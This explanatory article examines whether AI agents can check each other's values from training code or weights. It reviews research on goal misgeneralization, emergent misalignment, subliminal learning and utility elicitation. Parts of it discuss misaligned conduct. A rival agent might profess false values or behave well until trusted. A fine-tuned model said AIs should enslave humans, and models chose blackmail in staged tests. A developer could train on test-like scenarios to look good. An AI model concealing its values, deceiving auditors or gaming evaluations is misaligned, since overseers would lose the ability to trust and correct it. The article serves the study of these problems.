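# Training Code, Learned Values and the Inspection of a Rival Agent's Weights

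## Source code, weights and the wish to check another agent's values

A value audit is an inspection in which one party tries to establish what an agent values before acting on the answer. The inspector may be the company that built the agent or a regulator. It may also be a second agent with different goals, in which case the inspected agent may gain a lot by misrepresenting itself. Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted by a training procedure rather than written by hand. Nobody can read a goal from these weights the way a programmer reads a line of code. This complicates a long-standing idea in the theory of cooperation, that artificial agents could settle questions of trust by showing each other their source code.

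### The two-agent problem

Two agents that value different things and each hold part of a stock of resources can fight over the whole or agree to share it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who would leave wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who would change it to reduce animal suffering. If each side has an even chance of winning everything (worth 100 to it) or losing everything (worth 0), a fight is worth 50 to each on average. A settlement that each side values at 60 is better for both, and such settlements can exist because each side can give up what it cares about less.

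*Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) gave exchanges of this sort their name. After a moral trade, both parties think that the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* asks whether such trade could bring about a very good future even if most people were self-interested or attached to a misguided ideology, and only a fraction wanted to promote the good.

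Some pairs, however, have nothing to trade. In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the universe among people with different ideals, a reader imagines one person who regards the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who regards life in a fully AI-managed environment as torture. Each would see giving the other a share as creating something worse than nothing.

So A needs to know B's values as well as its strength. A can share and still come out ahead if B would spend its share on something A finds merely pointless, but A may prefer to fight, even at poor odds, if B would fill its share with something A abhors. B can work this out too, so if A would abhor its values, B has a strong reason to profess milder ones. A B with mild values would say the same things, so A learns very little from what B says. B's past conduct is only somewhat better evidence, because B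 can behave well until A decides.

### Why showing the code looked like an answer

People in this position rely on reputation, contracts and courts. Artificial agents seemed to have a better option, sharing their source code. The code determines what a program does with any given input, so a partner who reads it can work out in advance the decisions that a human partner could only guess.

An early version of the hope appears in a mailing-list message by Dai (2008), *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade, and bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge. Dai suggested that AIs would find merging more attractive. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer everything they own to it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Each side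 would only have to check the new AI while it was being built, which Dai said seemed much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running.

Merging also has the advantage for A and B that any value B kept hidden is left out, because the new agent pursues only what went into the formula. This holds provided that B hands over all its assets. But both sides must be able to write their values down as a function and check the new agent against it. If the new agent is a trained neural network, that check is no longer easy, even for parties who watched all of the training.

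Game theorists came to the same hope through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so both defect and get P, though both would prefer R. In another version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it moves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the simplest useful entry, CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, byte for byte. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most P, so neither player gains by switching. Theorists call such a stable pair a program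 equilibrium.

CliqueBot is brittle, since one extra space in the opponent's file makes it defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, showed that a natural class of agents can cooperate without being copies of one another and without prior arrangement. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set out a later, related agent in a few lines of pseudo-code. This agent, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. If it finds one, it cooperates. An opponent that will defect cannot exploit it, because no valid proof of that opponent's cooperation exists.

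These results hold for a single move in a game with known payoffs. A, however, has to judge what B will do with its share for years, in situations nobody has listed.

### A written goal and a learned one

For a hand-written agent even that larger task looks manageable. Take a delivery agent whose decisions come down to one line:

`best = max(options, key=lambda o: parcels_delivered(predict(o)))`

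The agent predicts the result of each option and picks the one in which the most parcels arrive. Its goal is defined in the function `parcels_delivered`, and an auditor who distrusts the name can read the function to see what it counts. The programmer might have hidden a clause elsewhere that replaces the goal on a certain date, but that clause is also text, so an auditor who reads the whole program will find it.

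Duclaux and colleagues use the word "program" broadly, so that it can mean software, model weights, a company's bylaws or a constitution. This is harmless for their theorems, but it obscures a difference between code and weights that matters a lot to an auditor. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models that write programs to play against each other, notes that people can inspect and test submitted code, and sometimes formally verify it (prove that it meets a specification), whereas neural weights are opaque.

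A neural network consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture, which a programmer writes, is the fixed sequence of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers those operations use, and they are found by training. In symbols, the output is y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, f the architecture and θ the full list of weights.

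How training does this is easiest to see in a very small case. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, published a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a miniature language model of the same general kind as the large ones. The file contains the architecture and the training procedure. The training data are 32,000 names, and the network learns to produce new ones. It starts with random weights and repeats one cycle:

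1. The program takes a name from the list, and for each position in it the network gives a probability to every character that could come next.
2. The program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong those predictions were. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the character that did come next, averaged over the name.
3. The program computes the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly.
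4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the plainest version of the rule, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size.

Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), a short guide to the script, reports that the loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37 over 1,000 of these gradient steps. Guessing blindly among 27 symbols would give a loss of 3.3. At 2.37, the network typically gives the right character a probability of about 9 per cent, up from under 4. It has learned something about how names are spelled, but no line of the file contains a rule about which letter tends to follow which. What it has learned is in the weights, which number 4,192 according to *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*.

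The final weights also depend on chance, because the script draws its starting weights at random. A number called the random seed determines those draws. According to *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an annotated version of the code, two people who run it with the same seed on different computers get identical results. With a different seed, the same 200 lines and the same names produce different weights.

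### The same procedure at full size

Large language models go through this cycle on a vast body of text in a phase called pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers. The network produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the gradient step makes well-rewarded attempts more likely.

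The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro in 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights. DeepSeek pretrained it on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then trained separate specialists for different domains by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce what others do. The published folder for running the model holds four Python files totaling 1,686 lines.

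| | microgpt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Code | about 200 lines, for training and running | 1,686 lines, for running only |
| Weights | 4,192 | 1.6 trillion |
| Training data | 32,000 names | more than 32 trillion tokens |

The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek's files rely on large software libraries and leave out the training code, but from one column to the other the code grows about eightfold and the weights about 380 million-fold. V4-Pro has nearly a billion weights for every line of code in that folder. An auditor could read the Python in a day or two. The weights fill 64 files, and DeepSeek's download page lists dozens of them at 13.9 gigabytes each.

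The number of weights also affects how much factual knowledge a model retains. V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same series, has 284 billion weights. At their highest reasoning settings, V4-Pro scored 57.9 and V4-Flash 34.1 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), attributes the gap on knowledge tests to size, since a model with more parameters (weights) retains more from pretraining. An auditor who had only the Python files could not find out which facts either model can recall, let alone what it is disposed to do.

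### Access to a network, and what reading it could mean

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. In V4-Pro, only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion weights, about 3 per cent, take part in processing any one token, because the architecture sends each token through a small selection of its components. An auditor who watches the network process a single token therefore learns nothing about what most of the weights would do with another token.

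How much an auditor can see depends on the terms of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only question the agent and study its replies. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Duclaux and colleagues point out that full transparency is rare in practice. A company may let outsiders query a model without exposing its weights, and two agents may know little more of each other than that they come from the same model family. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* asks how a running system can prove which code it is running now, or which it will run later. This is a problem for white-box access to a rival, but hardly for a company with its own model on its own machines.

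Even if A gets B's true weights, it is unclear what it would mean to read them. People have interpreted the phrase "inspecting each other's source code" in quite different ways, and it is puzzling when the code is a hundred lines of arithmetic and a few billion floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals).

"Source code" might refer to the architecture, loss function and training data used to produce an agent. With these, the random seed and enough computing power, agent A could in principle repeat agent B's training and check that it produces the same weights. A would then know where the weights came from, but would still have to find out what they do.

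The wish to check another agent's values by reading its source code might rest on a forecast that such agents will not be neural networks. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino wrote that the "source code" of a superintelligence will probably be a neural network, and that it is then far from clear that proving things about it is computationally feasible. Someone replied that this may not hold for superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Both views are guesses, though neural networks are what exist today.

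It might also be possible to translate weights into something readable, as a decompiler turns an executable back into passable source code. No tool does this for a whole large network, though interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations, has partial methods. Perhaps a sufficiently capable machine could do what people cannot. Some have suggested that agents could isolate the part of the network that encodes its goals instead of translating all of it. Others suspect that the goals are too entangled with everything else for such a part to exist.

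"Source code" is most usefully read loosely, as everything that determines an agent's behaviour, in a form the examiner can understand. The text of a hand-written program meets both conditions, but a network's weights and architecture meet only the first. They determine how the network responds to any input, apart from details of hardware and any randomness the operator adds when sampling its answers. B could give A all of this on a few disks, but not in a form A could understand.

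It is therefore an open question whether anyone can read a network's values from its weights, and how completely A must read B's values before relying on the result when B has reason to mislead A.

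## Why training code does not settle what a network comes to value

The training code is the part of a modern AI system that people can read from start to finish, so A might hope to leave B's weights alone and study the program that produced them. How far that gets A depends on what else went into the training. One can write the whole process as a function:

θ = Train(f, D, R, s)

As before, f is the architecture and θ the list of weights. D stands for the training data, R for the reward or loss, and s for the random seed. The code supplies f and the procedure Train. It supplies R only if the reward is a written rule, such as ten points for reaching a coin. Companies that train language models often use a second trained network as the reward, and then the reward code is little more than an instruction to load that network. The data come from outside the code, and anyone can change the seed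 without changing anything else in the code.

The claim that training code does not determine a network's weights is easy to confuse with the separate claim that the weights, once determined, do not show the network's values.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the code can fail to determine the outcome. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Suppose the output is how strongly an agent is drawn to an object, x1 is how yellow the object is, and x2 is how line-shaped it is. Every object in the training data is exactly as yellow as it is line-shaped, so x1 = x2 = x, and the target is also x.

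For the loss L = ½(w1x + w2x − x)², the gradients for w1 and w2 are both (w1 + w2 − 1)x², so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. The sum w1 + w2 moves towards 1, where the loss is zero, but the difference w1 − w2 stays at the value set by the random starting weights.

| Start (w1, w2) | Difference | End (w1, w2) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
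| (0.9, −0.3) | 1.2 | (1.1, −0.1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| (−0.3, 0.9) | −1.2 | (−0.1, 1.1) | 1 | −0.1 |

Both models fit the data perfectly, and no test using objects like those in training can tell them apart. They differ on the input (1, 0), which represents something yellow that isn't a line. One agent is strongly drawn to it and the other is slightly repelled, even though the architecture, data, loss and procedure were the same.

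One more training example would have removed the ambiguity. If the data also contained the object (1, 0) with target 0, the only perfect fit would be w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, and training would end there from any start. Programmers can also remove the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the size of the weights, as they often do. The difference between the two models then shrinks until both end near (0.5, 0.5). An auditor who saw that penalty in the code would learn something about the result. The code therefore influences what a network learns, but in general does not settle it.

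The example supports only the claim about code, because anyone who sees its trained weights, (1.1, −0.1), can tell that the agent relies on colour. Even networks far smaller than DeepSeek's can't be read this way.

### Equal test scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same ambiguity in networks of practical size. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, and the two-weight model is such a system.

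In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of pictures, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones. Any two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures, and on 51 per cent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

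D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease, identical except for the seed of their last training stage. The models diverged on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The researchers also trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. How much a copy relied on gender stereotypes depended on the seeds used in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

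The seed mattered little on artificially brightened pictures, where the 50 classifiers varied by only 0.3 points. Mislabeling a pixelated picture is also a mistake, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal, so experiments on agents are more informative for A's purposes.

### Agents that learned another goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but behaves as if it were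 pursuing something other than the reward.

An auditor who read the code would have seen that the coin was worth ten points and wrongly concluded that the agent was after coins. The reward was correct, but in the training levels going right could not be distinguished from going to the coin, just as colour could not be distinguished from shape in the two-weight model. The remedy was also the same. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably.

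In another experiment, an agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and earned points for using the keys to open chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In a third game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

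Langosco and colleagues also found that a trained agent need not contain one consistent goal. Their agents had two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials. Someone who studied only the critic would have expected the agent to stop.

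In these experiments the agents behaved consistently across several seeds, so someone who studied the training levels carefully might have foreseen the result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents behaved less consistently in larger samples. They simplified the maze until one training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each batch they changed only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the mazes.

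Most of their first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, and most of them found their way as well as before. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way the network receives a picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. Nothing in training favours one grid over the other, so the apparent preference for colour over shape was partly an arbitrary choice between the two grids.

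A third batch had 512 agents trained to reach a white line. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating as well as the best agents. Suppose B is such an agent, and A trains 100 copies from B's code and data with fresh seeds to see what they tend to pursue. If one agent in 512 turns out this way, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none of A's copies will.

The code can still narrow the possibilities, as the penalty on large weights did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives that a programmer might choose. It proves that an agent trained to maximise its average reward can learn a stand-in goal even when the optimisation is nearly perfect, whereas an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret cannot. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any environment.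 In experiments on small grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted the problem better, although they did not always find the policies the theory calls for.

All of these are toy environments with a few possible goals. The researchers knew where the ambiguity was because, in most cases, they had designed it into the environment.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Even someone who has read all of a language model's training data may not foresee what the model will learn from it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the best-known case, which they first described in 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security hole and did not mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

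The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. The rate of this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, rose to about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

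The controls matter most to an auditor. Models trained in the same way on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's requests explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Training on the same code in the answers therefore produced models with very different characters, depending on the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the network learns the intent implied by the examples, and that silently inserting a security hole implies bad intent. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

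*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn the narrow task without the general malice, but the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient, so training tends to settle on it.

The effect has also appeared in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained each family once on secure code and once on insecure code, using the same recipe both times. They then asked each of the eight standard questions 30 times, and alignment fell after the insecure code in all four families.

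The data does not have to look harmful, either. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a 2026 study of how fine-tuning shifts a model's politics, describes an experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to take on an unexpected identity. The study also reports an objection to this line of work, that fine-tuning on a single narrow dataset is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which mixes in much ordinary material. The objection is fair, and it probably means that the percentages above would be lower in a normal training run. But it should not reassure A much, because a rival that wanted to hide something would not have to train normally.

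Some evidence suggests that the outcome can be partly predicted from a model's activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this holds up, A could forecast some of the effect of B's training data, but only with access to B's network from before it was trained on that data.

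### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In the insecure-code experiment the cause was at least visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues found a case in 2025 where it was not, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure before they challenge how far it reaches:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
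2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers that remain. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it is the cat. An auditor could read every line of the student's training data and find only numbers.

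*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) rules out the possibility that training on any numbers would shift a model in this way, at least in a variant where students trained on numbers drive an image generator. When the teacher had a trait, students' image representations shifted towards it by 23.77 per cent on average if the trait was a pattern, and by 8.96 per cent if it was an art style. When the teacher had no trait, the figures were 0.26 and −0.07 per cent.

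Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. LoRA, the fine-tuning method in most of these experiments, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. The students picked up the preference most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same weights, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

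Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They found transfer when they trained every weight of models from Pythia, a family of small open models. They also asked how alike teacher and student must be. Cloud and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that the two should share their starting weights, and had seen no transfer between models that did not. Tang and colleagues used versions of one Pythia model that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

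| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So shared starting weights make a large difference, but they are not necessary. The median in the bottom row is small, but one student gained 61.1 points. The models have 160 million weights, compared with 4 to 7 billion in the main experiments by Nief and colleagues, and this difference in size may explain some of the disagreement about full fine-tuning.

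Training on the same list of numbers can make one network like an animal and have almost no effect on another. A dataset's effect depends on the network's existing weights, which depend on an earlier seed and earlier data. A therefore cannot judge B's fine-tuning data without knowing which network B trained on them.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. These lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family of open models. An auditor who knew to compare number frequencies might have caught the Pythia cases.

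*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also bears on the claim that weights do not display values. It follows a teacher model's love of owls down a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. By the tenth generation, students questioned without a system prompt showed no sign of the trait. The researchers then computed the difference between the activations of such a student and those of the original model, and added that difference to the original model as it ran. The original model began to express a liking for owls, which showed that the students still carried something of the trait that the questions had not brought out. The researchers counted only owls, so the intervention may have changed other preferences as well.

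### Cases where the training choices did predict character

Even so, developers often succeed in giving their models a certain character through their choice of training data. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic intends for its model Claude, that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". This is the developer's own description, but experiments have tested the idea.

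The cleanest experiment is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. They held back some of the scenarios so that no invented document covered them.

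| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Someone who knew that B had been trained on many stories about well-behaved AI could have predicted a large improvement, and would have been right even about situations the stories did not mention. The improvement lasted after all four models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt instructing them to behave well, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

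The opposite prediction was much less accurate. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points, and not at all in the held-back scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. An auditor who found those documents in B's training data and predicted worse behaviour would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

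In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested a deployed model on staged dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted this kind of temptation lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also contained reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

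Two details in that work limit what a rival could infer from a summary of the training data. In one successful dataset, Claude advised users who faced a dilemma of their own, then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The trained model misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time with that rewriting step and 19 per cent without it, yet both datasets could be described as "ethical advice in line with the constitution". Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test did well on the test but no better on other measures of misalignment, so a developer could deliberately train on such scenarios to look good.

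Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but outsiders have begun to work on the same methods. *Open Character Training* (2025) sets out a public recipe for training 11 different personas, each from a hand-written constitution, into three open models. Because a model may have had a trait anyway, such studies have to show that the trait came from the constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) deals with this by including rules that its model was not already inclined to follow, such as a preference about cheese. The model already followed the rule about honesty to some extent, so honest answers after training would be weaker evidence of the constitution's effect.

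The successful predictions give the direction and rough size of a change, averaged over many questions. This is very useful to a developer that wants to improve its next model. But A has to deal with one particular B. From a forecast that models trained like B misbehave in 9 per cent of scenarios, A cannot tell which scenarios those are, or whether they include B's treatment of A.

### What A gains from each disclosure

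Suppose that B gives A only its training code. A learns the size and structure of the network, the procedure that adjusted its weights, and the reward if the reward is a written rule. For the two-weight model, A would learn that B's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, but not what the weights are. A may pick up some clues, such as a penalty on large weights or an objective based on regret. But in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, the same training recipe produced a less aligned model or a more aligned one, depending on the code examples used as training data. A can't tell from the training code alone which of the two it is facing.

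If B also shares the training data, A's position improves a lot. In the two-weight case, A now knows that the weights sum to 1, so it can predict how B will treat any object like those in training. With a large network, A can look for gaps like those that misled the CoinRun agents and form a reasonable expectation of B's general character. A can also train its own copies of the network to see how they turn out. All this assumes that the data are complete, cover training from the initial random weights onward, and are what B actually used, which A might check by rerunning the training. Even then, A could badly misread the data, as the experts' failure to foresee emergent misalignment suggests. A could also overlook number lists like the ones that passed on a love of cats.

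If A also has the seed, and its hardware and software match B's, it can in principle compute B's weights exactly. A then knows the difference w1 − w2 and no longer has to worry that B is the one agent in 512. For a large model, however, this takes a great deal of computation, and B could have handed over the same files directly. A can then run the network on any input it thinks of, but the maze agents looked alike until someone put a green line next to a yellow gem. To avoid guessing which inputs would reveal B's values, A would have to find those values in the weights themselves, and for that it needs to know what a value in a neural network would be.

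## What counts as a value in a neural network

Suppose A's auditor reports that B values wild nature. If B were the hand-written delivery agent, this would be a claim about one function in its code. For a trained network, the claim could mean at least four things, and one can be true without the others.

| A value is... | "B values wild nature" then means | An auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| a pattern of choices | B's choices fit a scale on which outcomes with more wild nature rank higher | consistent choices over many pairs of outcomes |
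| an internal cause | something in the network represents wild nature as good, and this drives its choices | activations that track the ranking and that change the choices when altered |
| part of a persona | the character B is playing cares about wild nature | the character, and whatever switches it on or off |
| what survives reflection | B would still favour wild nature after thinking it through | where B's views settle, given time, facts and arguments |

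### Choices that fit a utility function

Economists infer what people value from what they choose. If someone can compare any two outcomes, and never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, a utility function can represent those preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often a model chooses x over y.

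The answers are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². Under this assumption, known as a Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the mean for x is one unit above the mean for y, and both variances are 1, the network should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. The researchers then check how well these numbers predict choices left out of the fit.

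The predictions were more accurate for networks that scored higher on MMLU, an exam-style test of capability. These networks also had fewer circular preferences. Deciding each pair among three outcomes by coin flip would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest networks was below 1 per cent. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest networks named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

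A developer would be unlikely to choose some of the fitted values. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. If the method works, A could use it to learn values that B does not report.

Even with a perfect fit, A would not know why B ranks outcomes as it does. B might want computing power for its own sake, or because it expects to use it for something A abhors. Mazeika and colleagues found signs that networks value some things as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, larger networks valued a starting situation roughly according to the results it made likely, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. An outcome's rank therefore depends partly on B's beliefs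 and can change when they do. The method also assumes that B answers truthfully. If B recognises the questionnaire, it can answer as an agent with milder values would, and the fit will be just as good.

### How well the fitted values hold up

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. Critics have tried other changes and got different results.

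In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On the scale without a neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as before. On the scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. Being forced to choose may have produced the ranking, although Mazeika and colleagues had found that forced choices can register indifference. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it picked option "A" in both orders, but it took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. GPT-4o's training may also have taught it to declare all lives equal without changing its other choices. Khan and colleagues' results are consistent with either explanation, and A would face the same uncertainty if B professed indifference.

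*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) compared the choices five models made between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. Rankings of 50 outcomes were similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

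A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what the post's author would choose. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences shift or only its prediction of what the user expects. Knowing the broad order of B's preferences would let A rule out that B welcomes nuclear war. To work out the terms of a settlement, A would also need to know how much of one good each side would give up for another, because that determines whether both gain.

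Framing also affects some models more than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how 30 models chose between earlier and later rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed. A would have to measure B's stability rather than infer it from tests on other models.

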